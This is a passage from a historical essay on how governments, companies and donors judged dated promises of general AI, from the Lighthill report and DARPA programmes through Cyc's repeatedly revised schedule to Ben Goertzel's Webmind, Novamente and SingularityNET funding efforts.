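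Michie thought "building robots" was the wrong name for the middle category. A robot was a piece of test equipment, he argued, like a wind tunnel, and nobody would call the building of wind tunnels the link between aircraft design and the study of birds. The link was aerodynamics, and AI needed a similar theory of intelligence. The comparison is a good one, but Michie admitted that the theory was still primitive. He wanted the council to let him import an American computer and to leave the choice of problems to the researchers, which was a lot to ask of a funder with doubts about the results. (The hated categories may have been partly his own. Agar found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field, complete with a bridge, in a report to the council in the mid-1960s.)

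The other three replies were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said that B should stand for "basic" research, without which the other two categories could hardly flourish. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill but warned that it would be disastrous to treat AI as either good or bad, because the label covered too varied a set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, supported Lighthill and proposed judging each technological project by exactly what it was meant to achieve, what it would need, and how likely it was to succeed.

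Lighthill's review gave no costed recommendations, and the version the council published left out everything he had written about particular British projects. Outsiders could argue with his view of AI in general but could not check his judgement of the laboratory whose funding was at stake.

### The cuts, and the verdict since

Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell. The University of Edinburgh held its own inquiry and reorganised its AI groups in 1974, moving Michie into a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. By 1979 the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). British confidence in the field did not recover for about a decade.

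It's hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused, because the Edinburgh staff had fallen out before he arrived. He later claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by allowing the university to move Michie aside. But in October 1982 Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, another Cambridge mathematician, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The next year the government began the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on computing, and the Edinburgh department grew from four academics to fifteen.

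The damage abroad was smaller than in the usual story of a worldwide collapse. Haigh points out that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, had 1,241 members when the report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership figures don't measure funding, however, and a few famous laboratories may have suffered even as the field grew.

Lighthill limited his forecast to the next 25 years. He was right that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence in that time and that the field would split into specialised branches, but he was much less accurate about the branches. He wrote that large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By July 1997, exactly 25 years after the date on his survey, Dragon Systems was selling a program that took dictation at normal speed with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The National Research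 Council traces that program to research that ARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon University between 1971 and 1975.

Dragon's method also exposed a gap in Lighthill's argument. He believed programs worked only when people put in detailed knowledge of the subject, and he thought machine learning was feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Dragon's founders, James and Janet Baker, relied instead on statistics, such as the probability that one English word would follow another. Today's general-purpose AI systems also learn mostly from data, on a much larger scale.

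Lighthill had good evidence in 1973 that the big promises about general AI would fail, and funders had reason to believe him. Ending AI research funding would still have been a mistake, because his evidence did not show that the research was poor value. He himself acknowledged that AI had produced programming languages that people used far outside the field.

### ARPA's review and the speech programme

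American officials had begun to ask for more practical work before Lighthill wrote. According to the National Research Council, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which limited the Defense Department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973 and attributes it to worries during the Vietnam War about military power over universities. Whichever date is right, Congress was concerned with the military's role in science, not with whether AI had kept its promises.

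In 1969, Lawrence Roberts took charge of ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own budget line, which made the spending easier for Congress and the Pentagon to examine. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but their researchers had to write more interim reports and show more results.

After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up the American Study Group to assess ARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included some of the field's leading researchers, raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. This is significant because its members knew the subject well. ARPA then moved money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey, lost substantial funding. The institute's Nils Nilsson and ten other Americans had written to Flowers in May 1973 protesting against the British report.

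ARPA was already trying a different kind of AI project, with a target and a deadline. In 1971 Roberts started a programme to make computers understand continuous speech, against the advice of a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anybody. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, cut this to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and hoped to continue for another five.

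A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test beforehand, and afterwards they could not agree on what the results meant. Some of ARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without funding the second five years. The research led in time to commercial dictation software.

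ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, did better when it returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984. It agreed the tests with the researchers in advance and ran them every year, and good techniques spread quickly between laboratories. Some critics thought the annual tests made everybody try the same few approaches.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, an engineer who had helped to invent liquid crystal displays, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. The American Study Group's findings had reached him when he was an assistant director of defence research. He drew up a set of questions for anyone proposing a project, which DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists. In paraphrase, they are:

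1. What do you want to achieve? Explain it without any jargon.
2. How do people do this now, and what can't they do?
3. What is new about your approach, and why do you expect it to work?
4. Who will benefit, and what will change if you succeed?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money do you need?
7. How much time do you need?
8. What tests will show, halfway through and at the end, whether you have succeeded?

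The AI researchers of the 1960s could have answered the questions about money and time, since their proposals stated both, but they would have struggled with the last question, about what would count as failure. McCarthy's group at Stanford and Minsky's at MIT had left that open, and even the speech programme had no agreed final test.

A proposal to build general AI could answer all eight questions and still be wrong, since a confident answer to the third is only an opinion. The halfway test helps most, because it lets the funder stop paying before all the money is spent. But a good halfway test is hard to write for general AI, because a program can do well on a tabletop of toy blocks and be useless anywhere else, as Lighthill's examples had shown.

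### Japan's Fifth Generation

Lighthill had written approvingly of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly. Japan's next large computing programme, the Fifth Generation project, was much more ambitious. The government announced it in 1981, and a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser calls it "a 10-year plan to build intelligent computers". A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, began the work in 1982 with money from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry.

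ICOT's engineers chose logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Cara's grandmother. ICOT wanted machines with many processors to draw huge numbers of these inferences at once. Howe writes that the project owed a lot to Edinburgh's version of the logic language Prolog, which David Warren developed in the department that survived the Lighthill cuts.

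The early plans also included computers that would understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and converse with their users. The project sounded more alarming abroad. In a 1983 book, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck presented it as a Japanese challenge to the world's computer industry. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, MCC, which later became the first home of Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense. Rivals had a reason to exaggerate the Japanese plan, because a threat from Japan helped them argue for more money at home.

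The project cost the Japanese government roughly ¥54 billion, or about $400 million. By 1992 ICOT had built several prototype machines, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and a logic language to run on them. These were achievements in parallel computing, but nobody could hold a normal conversation with the machines. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted specialised logic machines, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

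Final judgements of the project therefore depended a good deal on which promise people had in mind. ICOT delivered most of the hardware it had planned and trained many young researchers. It did not give Japan control of the computer industry, an outcome predicted mostly by foreigners, or deliver the fluent language and translation abilities described in the early plans. Those abilities had a ten-year deadline and would have been steps towards general AI, so the project counts as a dated promise of such steps, but not of general AI itself.

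### Strategic Computing

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. The agency wanted better machine vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems, as well as faster computers to run them. To interest the armed services, it chose three applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around its aircraft carriers.

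None of these applications was general AI. The pilot's assistant, for example, only had to understand air combat. But the programme was riskier than an ordinary engineering project, because DARPA promised three finished applications that depended on advances nobody had yet made. The National Research Council contrasts it with the Apollo moon landings, for which the basic science already existed.

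It changed the scale of American AI funding. The National Research Council's figures for federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars, show how much:

| Year | Without Strategic Computing | With Strategic Computing | Added by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 57 | 106 | 49 |
| 1985 | 94 | 157 | 63 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 | 116 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 | 92 |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 | 115 |

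The programme added about $435 million to AI research in those five years, all classed as applied research. About 60 per cent of the programme's money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

The contractors struggled to meet the main projects' milestones. Sometimes the AI did not work well enough, and sometimes it worked but did not fit into a larger military system. The Army's vehicle eventually followed roads on a test site near Denver, but shadows and changes in light could cause it to make errors, and it was never close to being able to cross a battlefield. The pilot's assistant ran in simulators. The Navy got the most practical use from its share, an expert system that helped the Pacific Fleet's headquarters reassign ships.

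In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that expert systems amounted to much, took over DARPA's computing office and began to cut AI projects. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, while its applied spending rose. The federal totals were also still rising that year, so they do not clearly show the cuts.

Managers also had commercial reasons for doubt. Several new companies sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, McCarthy's programming language, and much of their market depended on the programme. Cheaper general-purpose workstations ruined them within a few years. Buyers also found that a small change in working practice could make an expert system useless. DARPA and other agencies turned to using fast computers for problems such as weather prediction. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the 1980s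 as a government-funded bubble whose bursting started the real AI winter, a two-decade slump.

Strategic Computing mostly failed to keep its promise of three military applications on a schedule. It is less clear whether the Defense Department wasted its money, since the programme paid for the return to speech research and for a generation of graduate students. The National Research Council called the returns on federal AI spending as a whole "clearly enormous". However, it had been asked to study the case for government support of computing, and it gave no separate figure for this programme's returns.

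### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission was preparing a competition for very large research projects, which it called flagships, when Markram told his Oxford audience in 2009 that a brain could be built within ten years. It chose six finalists in 2011 and gave them money to write full proposals. Outside experts assessed the proposals before the Commission announced two winners in January 2013: Markram's Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Each was to cost about €1 billion over ten years, with the EU paying roughly half.

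Many neuroscientists thought the Commission had chosen badly. In July 2014 more than 150 signed an open letter to it, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to how a few people ran the project, and to its leaders' decision to drop research on cognition from its core. They said the project was too narrow and risked failing, and they threatened to boycott it unless the Commission arranged a genuinely independent review. Some of the signatories would have liked the money for their own research, but so many scientists rarely ask a funder in public to reconsider a grant in their own field.

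The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with the critics on most points. It called for new management, the return of research on cognition, and a focus on tools that other scientists could use. It also blamed both the project's leaders and the Commission for raising unrealistic expectations of what the project could achieve in ten years. Markram and the two scientists who had led the project with him lost control of the project.

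Within two years of the award, critics had therefore exposed overclaiming that a long selection process had missed or allowed. The Commission kept funding the project, but for a different purpose. The favourable final assessment of 2024 judged the project as research infrastructure, so that verdict is no evidence that Markram's original ten-year claim had been reasonable.

### The Beijing Institute for General AI

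China has a state-backed institute with general AI in its name. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had spent many years at American universities, founded it in Beijing in 2020. In 2024 the institute showed the public Tong Tong, a simulated little girl who could tidy a virtual room without instructions, and said she had the abilities of a child of three or four.

That description came from the institute itself. If the Chinese authorities have commissioned an outside review of it, the findings are not well known abroad, and neither is any deadline the institute agreed with its funders. Until a review or a deadline appears, the institute's goal is best treated as an aspiration. An outside review would need to cover how much the state has paid and what Tong Tong can do in a room her designers did not build.

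## Cyc, a single project followed for forty years

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat left his post at Stanford to give a computer common sense. He worked on the project, called Cyc, until he died in 2023. He published a schedule near the start and publicly revised it several times, which probably makes Cyc the best-documented promise with a deadline in the history of AI.

Lenat distrusted shortcuts because his own had failed. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that rediscovered mathematical ideas such as prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to try. He came to think that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already contains, so people would first have to enter a great deal of knowledge by hand.

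### Typing, reading and research

Lenat's staff would begin by spending years typing common sense into the system in a formal language, which Lenat compared to priming a pump. Once the system held enough, it would be able to understand ordinary text and add to its knowledge by reading. When it had caught up with what people knew, it would run its own experiments.

In *CYC*, a progress report, Lenat (1995) gave examples of the facts his staff entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopaedias leave such facts out because their readers already know them.

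The system was to combine these facts and draw conclusions. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, the project's first published plan, took an example from John McCarthy: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Here is a simplified version of the reasoning, in which the arrow means "if … then":

reactsTo(person, event) → aliveAfter(person, event)

reactsTo(Wellington, deathOfNapoleon)

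Therefore: aliveAfter(Wellington, deathOfNapoleon)

A human reader works out, without noticing, that Wellington outlived Napoleon, although that fact is in neither sentence. A computer can reach the same conclusion only if someone types in the rule on the first line.

Lenat and his colleagues hoped that enough of these rules would fix the main weakness of expert systems, which failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. A medical program of the time might conclude that a patient had a symptom whenever the patient answered yes to a question about it. With some general knowledge of conversation and memory, Cyc could infer that the patient might have misunderstood the question, misremembered or lied.

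### The 1985 plan

MCC, which American companies set up in response to the Fifth Generation project, funded Cyc. Lenat and his colleagues planned to encode about 400 articles, each of a different kind, from a one-volume encyclopaedia by 1988. Between 10 and 50 less specialised staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by 1993. None of the plan's eight goals was general intelligence, so the plan counts as a promise of a step towards general AI by a set date. Lenat and his colleagues described it in a paper for other researchers, and may have told MCC's members something different.

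They estimated that the second stage would take about 150 person-years. Most of the articles were one paragraph long, and they expected each person to encode a paragraph a day:

30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

(They gave only the daily rate and the total, so the 200 days is an inference.) Thirty people could do this in five years. The estimate left out the first 400 articles and half of the common-sense knowledge, which the researchers were entering themselves at a much slower rate.

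A paragraph a day was realistic only if most new articles resembled old ones. Somebody could then copy the entry for pewter and change a few details to make one for Britannia metal, a similar alloy. But new articles also required common-sense knowledge that the team had not yet entered. The encyclopaedia's article on coke, the fuel, had three sentences, and the team listed about a dozen things that its author had taken for granted, such as that nobody makes coke out of coal unless the coke is worth more than the coal. In 1985 each article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

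This is probably the assumption that failed. By 1990 the team had turned from the facts in encyclopaedia articles to the knowledge left unstated. In 1995 Lenat wrote that almost all the daily work went into specialised situations such as weddings, camping trips and shopping in a supermarket. Each of these involves its own common sense, so after ten years the project still needed new entries.

The team had also been too confident about its tools. In 1985 it said that AI researchers had known for years how to represent knowledge well enough for this job, but that "no one has sat down and done it". Its first language for representing knowledge made it awkward to state that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believed another wanted something, so the team had to switch to a richer form of logic.

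Even so, this was a better plan than most funders of AI had seen. Lenat and colleagues named a test of success for every goal, as Heilmeier had asked researchers to do at DARPA. They also wrote down what they would do if they missed a goal, so MCC could have held them to the plan. For instance, they would rethink the entire project if they could not encode an example of each kind of article within a few years.

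### The later dates

At the halfway point, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude in another five years. Many of the later targets appeared only in interviews and talks. Yuxi Liu's long 2025 essay, *Cyc*, collects them along with the project's costs. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) reprints the essay's opening verdict that Lenat's forty-year quest for general AI has failed.

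| Year of statement | Milestone | Target year | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode about 30,000 encyclopaedia articles | 1993 | 8 |
| 1990 | Finish priming the pump, so that Cyc can learn mainly by reading | 1995 | 5 |
| 1995 | Learn by reading and by machine learning | 2005 | up to 10 |
| 2001 | Know as many things as a typical person | 2007 | 6 |
| 2001 | Learn everything that humanity knows, then start doing research | 2011 | 10 |
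| 2016 | Finish the general knowledge, leaving specialist subjects | already reached | 0 |

The predicted wait did not shrink over time. Forecasts put learning by reading five years away in 1990 and up to ten years away in 1995. In 2001 Lenat expected volunteers on the internet to speed up the work, but he still expected the goals that followed to take six to ten years.

The wait fell to zero in 2016 only because the milestone had changed. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes Lenat on "the doneness of Cyc". He meant that most of the missing knowledge belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology, and that people would still enter it. In his last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2023, Lenat reported that his staff were still checking each new rule by hand.

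The amount of knowledge needed to "prime the pump", so that Cyc could begin to teach itself by reading, also varied. In 1991 a magazine gave Lenat's figure as about 10 million facts. In 1995 he wrote that the plan had been to enter a million by hand, and his staff had by then entered about that many. In 2015 he described the pump as 95 per cent primed, with 15 million facts. The team had therefore entered the planned million on time, but Cyc did not begin to teach itself.

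Forecasts of when Cyc would be in widespread use can be compared more fairly, because that milestone stayed roughly the same. In 1989 Lenat and Guha looked forward to a time around 2000 when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. In 2005 Lenat thought it could easily take another two decades for Cyc to underlie large numbers of ordinary programs. The expected wait had grown from about 11 years to about 20.

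Liu's chronology mostly agrees with Lenat's papers, but it drops some of his hedges. Liu writes that in 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years, but Lenat wrote only that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Liu also applies the 150 person-years to both stages of the 1985 plan, when it covered only the second. And Liu presents Cyc as a quest for general AI throughout, but the aim in the 1985 article was sturdier software that was easier to extend. By 1995 Lenat was writing elsewhere that general AI was in sight. These corrections make Lenat look more careful, but Cyc still missed its schedule. His own 1995 article gives the mid-1990s as the time when reading was supposed to begin.

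### What it cost

Liu estimates that Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions (single facts or rules), which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu pieced these figures together from interviews, talks and company documents, so they are approximate. They average $100,000 and 15,000 assertions per person-year.

In 1995 Lenat reported about a million assertions for a hundred person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn by reading, output per person should have risen far above that rate. Liu does find that the cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suspects this was because a client's written business rules are easier to enter than common sense.

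The number of assertions is a poor measure of progress. Lenat pointed out that Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and that a single rule could establish that people in one rarely work in another, unless one is a kind of the other. Without that rule, his staff would have needed about a million separate ones, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. Funding based on the number of assertions would have rewarded the team for writing the separate rules instead of the better general one.

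The 2,000 person-years can't fairly be compared directly with the 150 in the plan, because the total includes decades of software and client work. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram recalls that people at the start expected Cyc to take a few thousand person-years. If he is right, they estimated the effort quite well but were wrong about what it would achieve. But Wolfram was writing almost forty years later, and the 1985 article has no such figure.

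### Who paid, and what they could check

MCC supported Cyc for its first ten years. MCC's members could see the knowledge base grow and could ask for the results of the tests in the 1985 plan. They could not test the most important claim, that Cyc would go on to learn by reading, because that was due only at the end of the ten years. By then MCC was winding down, and in January 1995 Lenat's group left to form a company, Cycorp.

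Cycorp got its first large government contract in 1996. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million, of which the military had supplied $25 million, or about 42 per cent (Liu puts it at about half). After the attacks of September 2001, the intelligence agencies wanted help with large amounts of data, and Cycorp built them a terrorism database of more than 200,000 assertions. An analyst could type a question in English, choose among Cyc's interpretations of it and get an answer with its reasoning. An agency could compare these answers with its own files.

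Commercial clients could check their results in much the same way. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies, and its doctors could look up whether a patient on the list had had the relevant operation. MIT Technology Review reported that Cyc, in its work for financial firms, flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It had found from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit together know each other. A bank could investigate that lead without deciding whether Cyc would ever be intelligent.

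This is largely why the money continued. After 1995 most of Cycorp's clients were paying for a particular service, and they could renew the contract if the service worked, however late the larger promise was. Employees owned all the company's shares, so there were no outside investors to ask about the missed dates. But not all of the funding helped the original project, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of it pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

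Outsiders had much less information about Cyc. Cycorp gave away a small part of the system, OpenCyc, from 2001, but withdrew it in 2017. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2015 that several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately, but that none of the results had been published. Some funders may therefore have known a good deal about how well it worked.

Wolfram tried for years to get access to Cyc. His question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, could solve equations but not problems that take common sense, such as one about a girl who has seven marbles and loses three down a drain. He proposed that the two systems work on such problems together. Lenat promised him access several times but never gave it, and eventually said he was worried that Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". Wolfram sold a partly competing product, which would have been a good reason for caution,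 but Lenat passed up an easy test of exactly what Cyc was for.

### Lenat's defence

In 1995 Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started Cyc because they saw no alternative, "knowing we had little chance of success". Funders need to know when a project is unlikely to succeed. The 1985 article warned that some of the ideas might fail and promised useful lessons if they did, but it did not put the chance of success as low as Lenat later remembered it.

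Lenat's main argument was that nobody could avoid typing in knowledge by hand. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it means the demonstrators. He argued that statistics about words could not settle such cases, and that a machine first had to know something about police and demonstrators. This view was reasonable in 1995 but wrong. Language models that learned from text now handle these sentences easily, and Wolfram suspects that they could produce a great many of the statements Lenat's staff typed in. Lenat and Marcus accepted in 2023 that chatbots often understood English better than Cyc did.

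Lenat also defended Cyc on the grounds that it could show each step of its reasoning, which he thought essential for any system that people would trust with decisions about human life. This argument has held up better. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus credits him as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, meaning AI that reasons with explicit statements. Marcus favoured this approach and was Lenat's last co-author, but his point doesn't depend on Cyc having succeeded, because somebody had to try the idea at full scale to find out whether it worked.

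Cyc was arguably also worth paying for as a product. Lenat said Cycorp stayed profitable and free of debt, which is unusual for a small AI company over such a long period. He also said that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's questions were in the system before the clinic's project began. If so, Cyc's general knowledge saved the project a lot of work.

Liu argues that every known commercial use of Cyc relied on standard methods that larger firms such as Oracle and IBM also sold. Some former employees, writing on an internet forum, also doubted that their clients needed Cyc's common-sense knowledge at all. Neither Liu nor the former employees could compare Cyc with a rival on the same job, so whether the clients needed it remains an open question. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker modestly described the business as "the last surviving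 large expert system company."

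## Small companies and donor-funded groups that promised general AI

In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that he did not know how Cyc had stayed funded for so long. His own company, Webmind, had closed a week earlier, after three and a half years. Like Cyc, it had set out to build a thinking machine while supporting itself with simpler products.

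Small groups like Webmind leave a patchier record than government programmes do. Nobody reviews them for the public, and most of what survives comes from their founders, who tend to blame a lack of money for their failure.

### Webmind

Goertzel, a former university lecturer who later popularised the term AGI, wanted to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. He thought of a mind as a huge population of small programs, or agents, that detect patterns in one another and create new agents. Webmind's AI Engine was to run billions of these agents across many computers. It would start like a baby and learn by talking to its makers in a simulated world of files and data.

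Customers heard about a product narrower than general AI. Rogers, a trade reporter who covered the company when it was still called Intelligenesis, described software that would absorb and organise information from the internet and companies' own networks.

A co-founder's family provided the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. Wealthy readers of a column in *The Wall Street Journal* then sent cheques, and a friend made a large loan. A small Chicago venture capital firm invested next. In 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, invested and became chief executive.

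Goertzel thought that only a few of the early investors understood the design. The rest saw clever people doing something interesting during a boom. A partner at the Chicago firm sold the company as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". Investors would become incredibly rich if the machine worked, and otherwise they could tell people about an interesting swindle. They could sensibly bet on a small chance of a large payoff without judging whether the machine would work.

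Webmind had hired 130 people largely on the strength of its promise of general AI, which nobody could check. Investors could have checked its Market Predictor, a program that read the news and forecast share prices, because each forecast soon proved right or wrong, but the company found the program almost impossible to sell. Buyers had met too many frauds, and too many clever people who had fooled themselves. Even with Siciliano's reputation, the company got only as far as a small hedge fund.

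By the start of 2001, all the parts of the AI Engine, which had more than 750,000 lines of code, ran together for the first time. The system was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to begin teaching it. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and each experiment took too long for the staff to find good values. Goertzel compared the system to a rocket that lacked only its nosecone and called it three-quarters finished, which was generous because the missing quarter included nearly all of the learning.

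Webmind said in its bankruptcy notice that it had scheduled the engine, which was to have "true human-level intelligence", for completion in mid-2002. The company ran out of money and closed before that date. An overseas media company had withdrawn from a multimillion-dollar investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement round had also collapsed. Goertzel admitted that the work had already taken longer than he first projected.

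He later wished he had raised enough money for five years at the start, as chip designers sometimes do, though he acknowledged that chip designers start from a well-understood overall design. According to the notice, Webmind would probably file under Chapter 7, the American procedure for selling a company's assets to pay its creditors. Webmind had large debts and small revenues, so its shareholders probably recovered nothing.

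### Dates that depended on more money

Goertzel was looking for new backers within days. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), he wrote that his remaining team could finish a first version in 18 to 24 months with funding. He said this version would know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience. Two months later, in *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), he invited investors into a new firm that would use the technology to analyse data on genes and proteins.

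His longer-lived company was Novamente, which did paid software work while he refined the design. Its project plan survives only secondhand, in a cyberpunk blog post that relayed another site's account of it, *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (SFAM, 2006). Novamente expected that, with proper funding, it would have an infant-like program in a simulated world by 2007, the equivalent of a young child by 2009, and a machine that could reason abstractly in complex English by 2014 at the latest.

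The same year, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control or understanding. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine, covered a later talk and reported that he now had seven years left, with the caveat that he had meant ten years if people really tried. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' society, reported that he expected general AI and then superintelligence in three to eight years.

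| Year of statement | Goal | Condition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | Complete the human-level AI Engine | None stated | Mid-2002 |
| April 2001 | A first version that converses and learns | New funding | April 2003 at the latest |
| 2006 | Human-level AI | Proper funding | 2012, or 2014 at the latest |
| 2009 | A positive singularity | A real effort | 2016 |
| 2013 | Human-level AI | $80 million | 2021 |
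| 2024 | General AI, then superintelligence | None reported | 2027 to 2032 |

These dates kept moving later, as Lenat's did. Most also came with a condition, which makes them hard to judge. If a founder promises human-level AI in six years given proper funding, and proper funding never arrives, nobody can show that the promise was false.

The excuse has some merit. In *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel estimated that his team had built about 40 per cent of the design, depending on how one counted. The team had mostly chosen parts that were useful to Novamente's customers rather than those that would best support general AI. He also pointed out that 40 per cent of a brain doesn't do 40 per cent of what a brain does. But at Webmind he had a team of up to 50 scientists and engineers working on an earlier version of these ideas, and they produced a system too slow to teach.

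### The $80 million proposal

Goertzel's most detailed plan became public when the US Justice Department released files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who gave money to scientists. In *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (Goertzel, 2013), he offered to build human-level AI within eight years with a team of 80 for $80 million.

The work would extend OpenCog, free software that Goertzel and others had developed since 2008. OpenCog stores several kinds of memory in one large network, and different learning methods work on it together. When one method gets stuck, the system can convert the problem into a form that another can handle.

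This plan was much better for a funder than anything McCarthy or Minsky sent to ARPA. It set goals for every year in areas such as robotics, conversation and theorem-proving, so a funder could have stopped paying after any missed goal. In the third year the program was to pass an intelligence test for three-year-olds in a game world, and in the fifth year a test for five-year-olds. In the eighth it was to score well on an ordinary adult IQ test.

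The plan was most precise about its early stages and relied on conjecture for the most important part, the last three years, when the machine was supposed to go from a kindergarten level to an adult one. Goertzel argued that the first five years would solve the hardest problems and that the rest was a smaller step, but he conceded that it was difficult to project how fast the system would learn.

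The cost estimates had also changed a good deal. Epstein Exposed's *Goertzel-Arel 'Robot Toddler' AGI Proposal for Epstein Foundation* describes a 2010 request for $3 million to build a robot with the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old. In 2013, a program at roughly that level, with some specialist skills added, was to take five years at about $9 million a year, or fifteen times as much in total. The 2013 budget doesn't quite add up, since its yearly totals come to $85 million but the table gives $69 million before overheads. *Project PrimeAGI*, an undated set of slides for OpenCog, asked for only $6 million for a three-year first phase and put human-level AI between 2025 and 2030.

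Epstein did not pay for the $80 million plan. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel writes that he received about $360,000 from Epstein in total, and the largest item was a university fellowship in 2001. He writes that about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008, but the items he lists from 2009 on add up to $260,000. He says that he regrets taking the money and that he failed to do due diligence on Epstein.

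At their first meeting, Epstein asked why the work was not already well funded if it was so great. The answer could not have told him much about the work's merit, because hardly anyone was paying for general AI in 2001 and good and bad proposals alike would have lacked backers.

Some of Epstein's later donations mattered more than their size suggests, because the Hong Kong government required private matching money before it would support OpenCog research. Mycroft reports in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* that at least $113,000 from Epstein helped secure HK$8.9 million (about $1.1 million) in public grants. Mycroft also reports no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. A matching rule presumably lets a government rely on a private funder's judgement. Epstein, however, had no financial stake in the result, and Goertzel now thinks he wanted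 the company of scientists partly because it made him look respectable.

### The AGI token

Goertzel raised far more money in December 2017, when his new organisation, SingularityNET, sold digital tokens called AGI to the public. SingularityNET planned an online market where anyone could buy and sell AI services. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) explains that holders would use the tokens to pay for those services and to vote on how to run the network. Sophia, a humanoid robot, announced the sale at a conference in Lisbon.

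SingularityNET's token sale sold out in less than a minute. According to FinSMEs' *SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds to Build Next Generation AI* (2017), the public had asked for $361 million worth of tokens, ten times what was available. Ben Goertzel was delighted to have "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions", according to *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*.

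Formally, SingularityNET's token gave buyers the use of a marketplace, with no promised date for general AI and no claim on the machine if it was built. Buyers could check whether the marketplace worked and what the token was worth that day. The price rose more than tenfold within weeks, then later fell well below what the first buyers had paid. In 2024 SingularityNET merged the token with those of two other projects. By then the price had recovered to several times the original, in large part because of public excitement about other companies' AI.

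The sale also weakens the argument about funding. It raised nearly half of what Goertzel had asked for in 2013, though some of that money had to go to the marketplace. By December 2026 the project had not produced human-level AI.

### A chat program and a call centre

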